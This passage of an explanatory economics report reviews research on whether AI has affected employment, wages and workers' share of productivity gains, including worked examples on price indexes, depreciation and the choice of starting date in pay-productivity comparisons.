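Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. They note that this could mean that something else hurt young graduates, or that AI replaces the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT. In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap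 is about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data.

In Denmark, young people's employment also fell in several exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. They calculated that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs. Employers might still be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work later, and a comparison between adopters and non-adopters would not show this.

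### Did earnings rise in exposed occupations?

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found a large earnings gain in occupations exposed to AI, averaging $89 a week in 2010 prices, and almost no change in unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, from 2010 to August 2025. They compared each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed occupations whose earnings had followed the same path before ChatGPT, and took any later gap as their estimate of AI's effect.

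That estimate is implausibly large for an effect of chatbots. For someone earning $1,000 a week in those prices, it is a raise of about 9 percent, three times the share of working time that Danish users said they saved. It is also about twice the gap in the raw data, where weekly earnings rose $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and about $60 in the other half.

Part of the gain may come from a change in how the survey records high earnings. Until April 2024, to protect privacy, the public data listed anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning $2,884. Since then, the data have listed top earners at the average for the top 3 percent. If 5 percent of an occupation's workers earn more than the old cap and the new figure is $4,500, the occupation's average rises by about $80 a week, or roughly $55 in 2010 prices, even if nobody gets a raise. Exposed occupations pay more on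 average, so the change affects them more, and Chen and colleagues report that earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Matching occupations on their earlier earnings can't correct for this, because the change came later.

Average earnings in exposed occupations could also have risen because employers hired fewer low-paid beginners, as the ADP data suggest.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, use the same household survey in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* and avoid this second problem by comparing the same person's hourly earnings a year apart. They measure exposure by occupation and adoption by industry, based on the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. The table shows how much faster wages grew for a worker one standard deviation above average on each measure, holding the other constant.

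| | Before 2023 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher AI exposure | 0.79 points a year | 0.37 points a year |
| Higher AI adoption | 1.82 points a year | 0.25 points a year |

Wages still grow faster in jobs exposed to AI and in industries that adopt it, but the advantage has shrunk by about half for exposed jobs and by more than four-fifths for adopting industries. Ahn and Carollo interpret this as a sign of weaker demand for exposed workers. They control for the number of vacancies per job seeker in each occupation, which makes an ordinary hiring slowdown a less likely explanation.

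Language models can't have caused the early advantage, because the exposure scores rate what these models can do and the data begin years before they were in wide use. The advantage must reflect something else about these jobs, such as demand for the skills they require. The fall since 2023 is therefore more relevant to AI than the positive figures that remain, and it is in the opposite direction from the $89 gain.

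Since 2023, workers in exposed occupations who changed employers have had especially fast wage growth, while those who changed employers in high-adoption industries have had slower growth, though these estimates are imprecise. The exposure result resembles the Danish one and has the same weakness, because people tend to change jobs when they are offered more pay.

### How old the evidence is

Most of this research describes people who type questions into a chatbot. The customer-support study first appeared in 2023. In Denmark, where the pay records end in December 2024, about 80 percent of chatbot users used ChatGPT, and a typical user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day. The earnings study by Chen and colleagues stops in August 2025. None of these studies covers the AI agents that, by November 2026, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

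The ADP data and Ahn and Carollo's survey data reach mid-2026, so they include the first months of capable agents, but neither study observes which workers use agents. Both rank occupations mainly by scores from 2023, for which GPT-4 judged whether a language model, with some supporting software, could at least halve the time a task takes. Agents can now do work that scored low then, so workers who do that work may be in the comparison group, which would make any effect of AI look smaller than it is.

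Agents could also make the Danish method more informative, because any effect of larger time savings on pay would be easier to detect. If agents saved users 10 percent of their working time and the data ruled out an earnings effect above 2 percent, they would also rule out pass-through above 20 percent.

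## Studies of firms and industries that adopt AI

Comparing workers who use AI with those who don't misses any raise that an employer gives the whole team, and any pay growth that spreads across an industry. Studies of firms and industries can pick up both. Some also measure output and pay for the same businesses, so researchers can estimate how much of a gain goes to workers.

### Johnston and Makridis: 29 cents of each added dollar

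*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how workers and owners divide the gains from AI. It uses official job and wage records for more than 95 percent of US employers from 2017 to 2024. These wage records include bonuses and, in most states, stock options, which EPI's pay line leaves out.

Johnston and Makridis scored each industry in each state by how much of its work AI could do, based on the occupations it employed before the pandemic. Oil companies in Texas, for example, employ a different mix of programmers and bid writers from oil companies in Oklahoma. They removed the effects of anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year, such as a state tax cut or a national jump in oil prices. They then compared an industry's growth in states where it scored higher with its growth in states where it scored lower.

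In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Makridis and Johnston gave the results for one standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the difference between an average sector and a fairly exposed one. By 2024 it had raised output by about 10 percent, employment by 3.9 percent and the total wage bill by 4.8 percent. They took wages to be about 60 percent of output, which gives:

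workers' share of added output = 0.60 × 4.8 / 10 = 0.288, or about 29 cents per dollar

If workers had kept their old share of output, they would have received 60 cents. The article describes the other 71 cents as profits, but some of it must cover depreciation and taxes.

The sum is correct for those inputs, but the output effect is uncertain. It is 7 percent in the working paper's abstract. The table starts with output of $100 and wages of $60 and applies the article's 4.8 percent wage effect to both figures.

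| | Output up 10% | Output up 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Added output | $10.00 | $7.00 |
| Added wages | $2.88 | $2.88 |
| Workers' part of each added dollar | 29 cents | 41 cents |
| Labor share afterward | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Fall in the labor share, points | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The article also states that one standard deviation of exposure lowers the labor share by five percentage points. That doesn't match its other figures. A fall from 60 to 57.2 percent is 2.8 points, or about 5 percent of the original share, so "percentage points" is probably a mistake for "percent." If the share had fallen to 55 percent, the wage bill would have grown by only 0.8 percent.

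Most of the 29 cents pays for additional jobs. Employment rose 3.9 percent, so paying the new workers at the old rate accounts for $2.34 of the $2.88, which leaves 54 cents for raises. Output per worker rose about 5.9 percent and pay per worker about 0.9 percent, so the average worker received about 9 cents of each extra dollar they produced. Measured as a ratio of percentage changes, pass-through was about 15 percent, at the top of the 5 to 15 percent range that earlier research found for firms. With the 7 percent output effect instead, it would be about twice as high.

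Whether the new jobs are a gain for workers depends on where those workers were employed before. Someone who leaves a similar job in a less exposed industry adds to the exposed industry's wage bill without earning any more. Makridis and Johnston acknowledge that they do not study movement between sectors.

They also split exposure into two types. Where AI needs a person to work with it, employment rose about 4 percent and wages also rose. Where AI can do the work alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. Their example of the first type is radiology, where software flags suspicious scans but doctors make the diagnosis. US hospitals offered a record 1,451 radiology training positions in 2025.

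Makridis and Johnston checked the pay results against a large Census Bureau survey of individuals. By 2023–2024, an increase of one standard deviation in AI exposure was associated with hourly wages about 1 percent higher, close to the 0.9 percent implied by the employer records. The gain was 1.4 percent for college graduates and 0.46 percent for other workers. Workers aged 22 to 30 gained more than older ones, which is surprising because young people's employment has fallen so far in exposed occupations. Both findings could be true if the young people who still get hired are better qualified.

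The wage effects were much larger when Makridis and Johnston counted people who changed occupation. They think this is one reason Humlum and Vestergaard, who compared Danes within the same occupation, found no effect. The job gains appeared only in states where workers changed jobs often before AI arrived, and wages responded less in states with low turnover. Makridis and Johnston conclude that governments should remove obstacles to changing jobs, such as unnecessary occupational licenses. But states with high turnover may differ in other ways, such as how fast their populations are growing.

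### Does the price-index dispute affect the estimate?

Makridis and Johnston describe their output measure as "real" but do not say whether the wage bill is also adjusted for inflation. If it is not, the 29-cent figure could be badly wrong.

*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a 2026 paper by Highfill and Samuels of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the 11 industries that use AI most with 50 others. In 2022 and 2023, output prices grew about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly in the AI-intensive industries. If prices in Johnston and Makridis's exposed sectors also ended up about 4.5 percent lower, a 10 percent rise in real output would be only a 5 percent rise in dollars. Workers would receive 58 cents of each added dollar, and the labor share would barely move.

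Johnston and Makridis's method probably prevents this error. The Bureau adjusts each state's output for inflation mainly with national prices for each industry. If Johnston and Makridis used those figures, the same price index applies to oil in Texas and in Oklahoma, and it cancels out when they compare the two. They are then in effect comparing dollars of output with dollars of pay, as the labor share requires. Prices could still distort the result where an industry makes different products in different states.

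### Why the effects start in 2021

Output and employment in the exposed sectors began to pull ahead in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier business tools, including GitHub Copilot for programmers, Jasper for marketing copy and Microsoft products built on GPT-3. They point out that venture capital investment in AI startups rose 139 percent in 2021.

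This explanation is hard to accept for an effect as large as 10 percent. Startup investment reflects what investors expected and is weak evidence of how many people used the products. Copilot was in limited preview in 2021 and did not go on general sale until June 2022. A coding assistant that few programmers had could hardly have raised the output of whole industries.

Remote work is a more plausible cause of the early gains. Many of the jobs that AI could help with, such as programming and writing, can also be done from home. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) links occupations' exposure to generative AI with their suitability for remote work, and firms' remote hiring during the pandemic with their later demand for AI skills. The controls for each state and each industry don't rule out this explanation. If the oil industry employs more programmers in one state, that state probably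 has more head offices and fewer drilling crews, and office staff could keep working from home during the pandemic while drilling crews could not.

Pandemic data are also unreliable in general. Syverson (2026) notes in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that US productivity jumped and then fell back during the pandemic. He thinks this was probably mostly a measurement effect, because the mix of people at work and how intensively businesses used their staff and equipment both changed.

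Research on hiring has a similar timing problem, but in the opposite direction. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, lists remote work and overhiring during the pandemic as other possible causes. Exposed jobs therefore seem to have boomed in 2021 and slumped in 2022 for reasons that had little to do with AI, so the estimated effect of AI depends heavily on whether a study starts in 2021 or 2022.

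Measuring actual use of AI instead of exposure to it doesn't remove the difficulty. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, used a Gallup survey that asked workers how often they used AI in 2025 and 2026. Industries in states where workers used it more had stronger output growth after 2020, and possibly more jobs. When they measured AI use with a Census Bureau survey of employers instead, the output pattern disappeared. They call their estimates descriptive. AI use in 2025 can't have caused growth in 2021, so part of the pattern may be that growing businesses adopt AI.

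Other industry data suggest that AI's effect on national productivity is still small. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI. But a small set of industries accounts for most of the rise in US productivity since late 2022, and AI adoption explains little of that rise.

Highfill and Samuels also examined labor's share of each industry's gross output, which includes the cost of materials. In 2022 and 2023, that share fell about 1.1 percentage points a year faster in the AI-intensive industries than in the others. But its average level in those two years was almost exactly what you would expect from the industries' earlier history. Both results can hold if labor's share in AI-intensive industries was roughly 1.5 points higher than usual in 2021 and then returned to normal. The end of a hiring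 boom would explain that pattern at least as well as AI replacing workers would.

### Adopters that already paid more

Firm studies use data on which companies have adopted AI instead of inferring it from occupations. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12,000 companies in the European Union and the United States. It found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent on average in the short run and did not reduce employment. Workers at companies that adopted AI also earned higher wages. Medium-sized and large companies gained the most.

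Simply comparing companies that use AI with those that don't would be misleading, because a company that is doing well may have more money to spend on AI. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore assigned each European company the AI adoption rate of similar American companies. A Spanish machinery maker with 300 employees, for example, would get the rate of American machinery makers of about that size, which its own success can't affect. The method would still give the wrong answer if something other than AI, such as strong worldwide demand for machinery, raised both American adoption and Spanish productivity.

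*AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the productivity gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. If annual output per worker rises from $100 to $104 and the extra equipment and software cost $3 per worker, only $1 of new income is left for workers and owners to divide. An employer who then raised pay by 4 percent could lose money.

The higher wages are also hard to interpret, because companies that adopt AI may have paid more before they adopted it. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of Italian companies, found that about 10 percent of them used AI in 2024. Adopters tended to be larger, to do more knowledge-intensive work and to have higher labor costs. A large company can spread the cost of setting up AI over more staff, and a company with expensive staff saves more with each hour of work that AI takes over.

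Companies that adopt AI may already have paid more before adopting it, just as Danish chatbot users already earned more before ChatGPT, so AI can explain only a change in the pay gap between adopters and other companies. Even a wider gap might not mean that anyone got a raise. The Italian study, which did compare changes over time, found that adoption raised productivity and profitability and shifted employment toward higher-skilled occupations. That shift raises a company's average wage even if nobody's pay changes.

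### Freelancers and new hires

Some of the best data on firms replacing labor with AI come from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works for Ramp, followed companies that hired people through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of their total spending had fallen from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the companies had stopped using the marketplaces.

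Among the companies that had relied most on freelancers, each $1 cut from marketplace spending came with only 3 cents of extra spending on AI, compared with 30 cents in the next group. Stevens thinks the true figure lies between the two, and notes that neither counts the cost of engineers or computing to run the AI systems. There is also a statistical problem, because Stevens ranks companies by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in one quarter of 2022. The top group therefore includes companies that happened to have a big freelance project at the time, and their spending would have fallen back anyway.

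A company that replaces freelancers with AI can look more productive while its employees gain nothing. Suppose it sells $1,000 of services and replaces a freelancer who supplied $100 of them with a $3 AI subscription. Its own output, after subtracting what it buys from others, rises from $900 to $997. Its employees work the same hours, so output per hour rises 11 percent. Total output in dollars across the economy is unchanged, but the freelancer loses $100, while the company's owners gain $97 and the AI provider takes in $3. EPI's pay line would not include the freelancer's loss because it excludes the self-employed.

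Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, studied what US companies pay new hires. They used data on 138 million workers, built largely from online professional profiles, to compare the fifth of companies least exposed to AI with all the others.

| New positions at exposed companies | Starting pay after ChatGPT, relative to the least exposed companies |
|---|---|
| All levels | −4.5% |
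| Junior | −6.3% |
| Mid-level | −5.9% |
| Senior | stable or higher |
| Most exposed fifth of companies, all levels | −7.7% |

Starting pay at the two groups of companies followed the same path before ChatGPT, which strengthens the case that AI was responsible. Azar and colleagues adjusted pay with the CPI, but the choice of index doesn't affect these results because the same index applies to both groups.

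The pay figures are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The data provider had about 200 million salary observations, from job advertisements, visa paperwork and workers' own reports, and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Exposed companies also began hiring people with less education for junior and mid-level jobs, so some of the fall in pay may come from a change in who was hired instead of lower pay for the same workers. ADP's payroll records, which list what employers paid, show no clear link between exposure and starting pay for young new hires.

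Azar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same official employer records that Johnston and Makridis used and again found that exposure to AI lowered wages, whereas Johnston and Makridis found that it raised them. The two teams chose different comparison groups and starting points. Azar and colleagues measure changes from 2021, when exposed sectors were already booming. Until someone reconciles the two results, the direction of AI's effect on pay in exposed industries is in doubt.

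### A rising labor share in China

Johnston and Makridis found a falling labor share, but Zhu, Chen and Zhang found the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, a study of companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2008 to 2022. They counted 221 AI terms in the management discussion section of annual reports and found that companies that used more of them paid a larger share of revenue to their employees. Almost all of the gain went to ordinary staff rather than executives. Companies with more AI terms also employed more highly skilled people and had cut few low-skilled jobs.

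The reported effect is too large to be credible, though its direction could still be right. According to the paper, a 10-percentage-point rise in AI intensity raises the labor share by 2.3 points. But the paper measures AI intensity as the logarithm of a word count, so 10 points presumably means 0.1 on that scale. A company one standard deviation above average in AI intensity would then have a labor share 28 points higher than the average company's, in a sample where the average labor share is 13 percent.

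The average is so low because Zhu and colleagues divide pay by revenue, which includes the cost of materials. This can make the labor share rise even when workers gain nothing. For example, a manufacturer might have revenue of $100, materials costs of $70 and pay of $13. If AI reduces waste, so that materials cost $60, and the manufacturer lowers its prices until revenue is $90, pay rises from 13 to 14.4 percent of revenue. But it is still 43 percent of revenue minus materials. Managers may also mention AI to impress investors without using much of it. The data end just as generative AI arrived.

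### What executives report

Surveys ask managers directly what AI has done, which avoids the problem of separating its effects from other influences. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives said AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025, and they expected a gain of 3.0 percent in 2026.

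Baslandze and colleagues then calculated a second figure from the same executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and headcount. If AI raises revenue by 0.5 percent and cuts staff by 0.1 percent, revenue per employee rises about 0.6 percent. By this method, the gain for 2025 was about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

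Baslandze and colleagues think the reported gains are larger mainly because revenue takes time to arrive and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. If AI lets an accounting team close the books two days early, the finance chief can reasonably report higher productivity, but revenue per employee stays the same because the company hasn't sold more or cut jobs. Revenue also understates the gain if companies use the savings to cut prices. Executives who approved the spending on AI may also overrate the gains.

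This difference affects how we should read low estimates of pass-through. If staff became 1.8 percent more productive but revenue per employee rose only 0.4 to 0.8 percent, an employer who raised pay by the same percentage as revenue per employee would appear to pass on only about 20 to 45 percent of the gain. The rest of the gain would not yet have brought in any money for the employer to keep.

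Capital deepening explained only a small part of these gains, unlike in Europe. In an August summary of the survey in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) described AI adoption as "widespread but shallow", with most adopters renting AI from outside providers. The median company expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, while the average was $8.3 million because a few large companies spend so much. Subscriptions are a running cost, so they reduce the revenue left to share with workers.

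A larger survey found even smaller effects. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The other survey's average gain of 1.8 percent is compatible with this, since a fifth of firms gaining 9 percent and the rest gaining nothing would produce the same average.

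The main results of both surveys concern productivity and jobs, but the forecasts also have implications for pay. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, so about half of the productivity gain they forecast would come from having fewer workers. If pay per worker stayed the same, a labor share of 60 percent would fall to about 59.1 percent. To prevent that, AI would have to raise pay per worker by about 1.5 percent. Employees in the same study expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

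Executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026. Large companies planned cuts, small ones expected to hire slightly more, and routine clerical jobs were the most likely to be cut. Executives in this survey have usually forecast their own companies' sales and wage growth well, but forecasts about AI have been less accurate. TechInformed reported that in late 2023 US businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecasts of AI use were close to correct.

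### Which designs can measure workers' share of the gain

Researchers need AI's effects on output and on total pay to estimate workers' share of a gain, and both must be measured for the same businesses and in the same prices. Few of these studies meet all these conditions.

| Study | Output | Pay | Can it give workers' share of the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Makridis | Industry output | Total wages | Yes, if AI caused both effects |
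| Aldasoro and colleagues | Output per worker | Average wages | Only with the size of the wage effect and the cost of the new capital |
| Highfill and Samuels | Prices and cost shares | Labor's share of output | No, because they do not isolate AI's effect |
| Azar and colleagues | None | Starting pay | No |
| Stevens | None | Spending on freelancers | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Revenue | Pay as a share of revenue | No, because revenue includes materials |
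| Baslandze and colleagues | Reported productivity and revenue per employee | None | No |

Johnston and Makridis come closest to measuring the share of AI productivity gains that reaches workers' pay, but their figure is a ratio of two estimates, so an error in either changes it. The figure would also be meaningless if remote work caused most of the growth in output.

Comparisons between businesses also miss any gain that goes to customers. Suppose AI saves a company $10 per order, and the company cuts its price by $4 and raises pay by $2 per order. Its workers get a third of the $6 that stays in the company but only a fifth of the whole gain. Many of the customers who save $4 work at other companies, and their savings do not appear in any company's payroll.

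## One set of gains under different measures: a worked example

Savings that companies pass on to customers show up only in data for the whole economy, but those data can support very different conclusions depending on the measures we choose. The example below covers an invented decade in which companies buy a lot of AI hardware that wears out quickly.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, adjusted with output prices | 100 | 130 |
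| Depreciation as a share of output | 17% | 21% |
| Output prices | 100 | 120 |
| Consumer prices | 100 | 126 |
| Labor share of gross output | 57% | 54% |
| Median worker's hourly pay, in current dollars | $30 | $42 |

Everything else follows from these six rows:

net productivity = 1.30 × (0.79 / 0.83) = 1.237

average pay in output prices = 1.30 × (0.54 / 0.57) = 1.232

average pay in consumer prices = 1.232 × (1.20 / 1.26) = 1.173

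median pay in consumer prices = 1.40 / 1.26 = 1.111

| Growth over the decade | In output prices | In consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gross productivity | 30.0% | 23.8% |
| Net productivity | 23.7% | 17.8% |
| Average pay | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Median pay | 16.7% | 11.1% |

By Sherk's method, average pay rose 23.2 percent and net productivity rose 23.7 percent, both adjusted for inflation using output prices, so pay kept up. This comparison shows whether employers as a whole still pay workers the same share of what they produce, after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

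By the method EPI used before 2021, the median worker's pay rose 11.1 percent adjusted for consumer prices, while net productivity rose 23.7 percent adjusted for output prices, so pay grew less than half as much as productivity. This comparison measures how much of the growth in production reached the median worker as buying power, whatever the reasons for the gap.

EPI's current method puts both pay and productivity in consumer prices. Median pay grew 11.1 percent and net productivity 17.8 percent, so the median worker got a little over 60 percent of the growth in what an hour's output could buy. This is the best of the three measures for judging living standards, because the economy could have paid for its benchmark. Net output per hour rose 48.5 percent in current dollars, so a median worker who kept pace would have earned about $44.50 an hour instead of $42. The older method implies a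 benchmark of about $46.80. Giving everyone a raise that large would have required the labor share of net output to rise from 68.7 to 72.1 percent.

The choice between gross and net output also changes the apparent causes of the gap. Median pay in consumer prices ended about 10 percent behind net productivity in output prices. Pay inequality accounts for half of that gap, prices for about 45 percent and the labor share for about 4 percent. The gap with gross productivity is about 15 percent, and each of the three causes accounts for roughly a third of it.

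A small error in the depreciation estimate would also matter. If depreciation had reached 23 percent of output instead of the estimated 21, net productivity would have risen only 20.6 percent, less than average pay.

### What hourly pay hides

All of these figures are per hour of work, so they leave out people without jobs. Suppose an economy has ten workers. Five earn $20 an hour and five earn $60, and together they produce $600 an hour. AI then does the work of two of the $20 workers, who lose their jobs, and output stays the same. To keep the arithmetic simple, the AI costs nothing.

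| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Output per hour of work | $60 | $75 | +25% |
| Average hourly pay | $40 | $45 | +12.5% |
| Median hourly pay | $40 | $60 | +50% |
| Total pay for each hour | $400 | $360 | −10% |
| Pay per person, counting the two without jobs | $40 | $36 | −10% |

Nobody got a raise and two people lost all their income, yet average pay grew half as fast as productivity, which looks like 50 percent pass-through. The median is usually less distorted by a few very high earners, but here it is even more misleading. It rises from $40 to $60 because low-paid workers dropped out of the count.

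The labor share does reflect the loss, falling from 66.7 to 60 percent. But it would fall by the same amount if all ten workers kept their jobs and took a 10 percent pay cut. Telling the two cases apart requires a count of people with jobs, or a pay index that follows a fixed mix of jobs, such as the Employment Cost Index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every quarter. In the example, that index would show no change in pay, because the eight remaining workers earn what they earned before.

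EPI's pay index jumped in this way during the pandemic layoffs of spring 2020. It then fell 4.7 percent by the third quarter of 2022, as low-paid workers returned to their jobs and prices rose faster than pay. Anyone who uses that index to study AI has to choose a starting point in or near this rise and fall.

### The same choices with real data

Pay and productivity growth compare very differently depending on the starting date. Late 2022 seems a natural choice because ChatGPT came out then. In the table that the Economic Policy Institute published in July 2026, productivity rose 7.3 percent between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, while the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers rose 5.1 percent, about 70 percent as much.

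| Start of the comparison | Productivity growth to early 2026 | Pay growth to early 2026 | Pay growth ÷ productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 11.9% | 6.2% | 52% |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 8.4% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 7.3% | 5.1% | 70% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.8% | 1.5% | 53% |

Starting in late 2022 makes pay growth in the AI years look stronger, because inflation had just reduced real pay. The pay index didn't return to its early-2021 level until the second quarter of 2024, so some of the 5.1 percent is a recovery from that decline. The result also depends on the end point. If we extend the comparison to the third quarter of 2026, pay has grown only about half as fast as productivity.

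The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes an output price series alongside its pay figures, so we can also change the price index. The table below compares BLS figures for nonfarm business with EPI's for the whole economy. In the second column, pay and productivity come from the December 2026 BLS release, and output prices, which rose 4.1 percent, come from the preliminary November release.

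| Growth | First quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2026 | Year to third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross productivity, nonfarm business | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Net productivity, whole economy (EPI) | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Average pay in output prices | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Average pay in consumer prices | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Production and nonsupervisory pay in consumer prices (EPI) | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Over the two years to early 2026, the choice of price index made almost no difference to measured growth in average pay. It mattered more in the latest year, when the output-price method that Heritage prefers gave the less favorable result for workers, the reverse of the invented decade. Average hourly pay rose 4.2 percent in current dollars, barely more than output prices, so by that method real pay hardly grew, while productivity rose 2.4 percent.

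The EPI figures in the first column are also older than the Bureau's, because EPI published its table in July, before the government's annual revision in September. Differences of a few tenths of a point between rows may be due entirely to that revision.

Revisions are a bigger problem for the one-year figures. In September, the Bureau estimated that hourly pay grew at an annual rate of 2.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. It changed that estimate to 4.0 percent in November and 3.0 percent in December. The Bureau says its third estimate of a quarter's productivity growth is between 1.1 points lower and 1.4 points higher than its first about 80 percent of the time. Those are annual rates, so a revision of 1.3 points to one quarter changes growth over the year by about 0.3 points. In December, for example, the Bureau revised third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, which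 raised growth over the year from 2.1 to 2.4 percent.

### Did AI cause any of it?

Even with perfect data, a chart of pay and productivity can't show how much of a gap comes from AI. EPI's productivity index grew 1.4 percent a year in the five years before the pandemic. If it would have kept growing at that rate without AI, and AI caused all of the extra growth since late 2022, then AI had raised productivity by about 2.5 percent by early 2026. If typical pay would have risen the same 5.1 percent without AI, workers got nothing from it. If pay would have risen only about 2.5 percent, they got the whole gain. EPI's pay and productivity lines would look the same in both cases.

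It is also far from clear that AI caused the extra growth. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson puts productivity growth at about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. He doubts that AI alone started the pickup, because when it began, spending on AI was still tiny and people were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. AI could be contributing by now, since investment in it was large enough by 2025 to stand out in national statistics.

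Syverson also compared industries and found that sectors that had adopted more AI by 2025 tended to add more to national productivity growth than they had before the pandemic, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with a big productivity gain and little AI adoption. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, though he warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit.

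Philip Luck is more skeptical in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Luck points out that output has grown about as fast as it did before the pandemic, while hours have grown much more slowly. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. Luck thinks companies kept more staff than they needed through 2020 and 2021 and have since been letting staff numbers shrink, which would raise output per hour without any new technology.

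To test this, Luck checked which industries cut hours after 2022. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted the cuts, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The amount of surplus labor an industry had kept did predict them, even in a regression that included AI exposure. Part of that result could come from measurement error, since an industry whose 2021 hours were overstated would seem to have hoarded labor and then shed it.

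CSIS also cites a San Francisco Fed measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. That is the strongest evidence against a technology boom up to that point, but it doesn't cover the third-quarter jump in productivity. Luck's detailed industry productivity figures stop in 2024, before companies had capable AI agents.

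If Luck is right, a pay gap that opened after 2022 has little to do with AI. Suppose a firm needs 95 people but employs 100. When it drops the extra five, output per hour rises 5.3 percent, hourly pay stays the same and the labor share falls by 5 percent. The chart would show a productivity gain that didn't reach workers' pay. But shedding surplus workers should only return the labor share to its level before firms hoarded them, and the share is now the lowest on record. Something else must also be pushing it down, and AI, tariffs, oil prices and depreciation are all candidates.

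In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes the rise in productivity to investment in equipment and research, and to workers who found better jobs after the pandemic and have stayed long enough to become good at them. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at Nationwide, says pay is growing but inflation is eroding the gains. Longer tenure and AI could both raise output per hour in the same office, and national totals would not separate their effects.

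A wrong guess about what caused the recent pickup in productivity growth would be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office added an AI effect to its productivity forecast for the first time in February 2026. If the pickup turns out to be temporary, federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than projected, according to CSIS.

### Gains and costs that the accounts miss

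Companies that adopt AI spend a lot of time reorganizing, which the national accounts mostly treat as a cost rather than an investment. Syverson calls the result a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity growth is too low while companies reorganize and too high once the reorganization starts to raise output. In earlier work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, he found that the low phase for other technologies could last well over a decade.

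This can make pay appear to lag productivity when it hasn't. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $50 of output an hour and earn $30 an hour. For a year, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI. The accounts include everyone's pay but only the other 90 workers' output, so measured output per hour falls to $45 and the labor share rises from 60 to 67 percent. The next year all 100 are back at their usual jobs, and the new way of working has raised output to $55 an hour. The firm raises pay by 10 percent, to $33, returning the labor share to 60 percent. But a chart that started in the year of the redesign would show productivity up 22 percent and pay up 10 percent.

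Gains from free services never enter the accounts, so they move neither the pay line nor the productivity line, whichever price index we use. These gains can be large compared with a raise. If a free chatbot saves two hours of household paperwork a week for someone who earns $25 an hour full-time, the time saved is worth about $2,600 a year, or 5 percent of their salary.

### Data that would help

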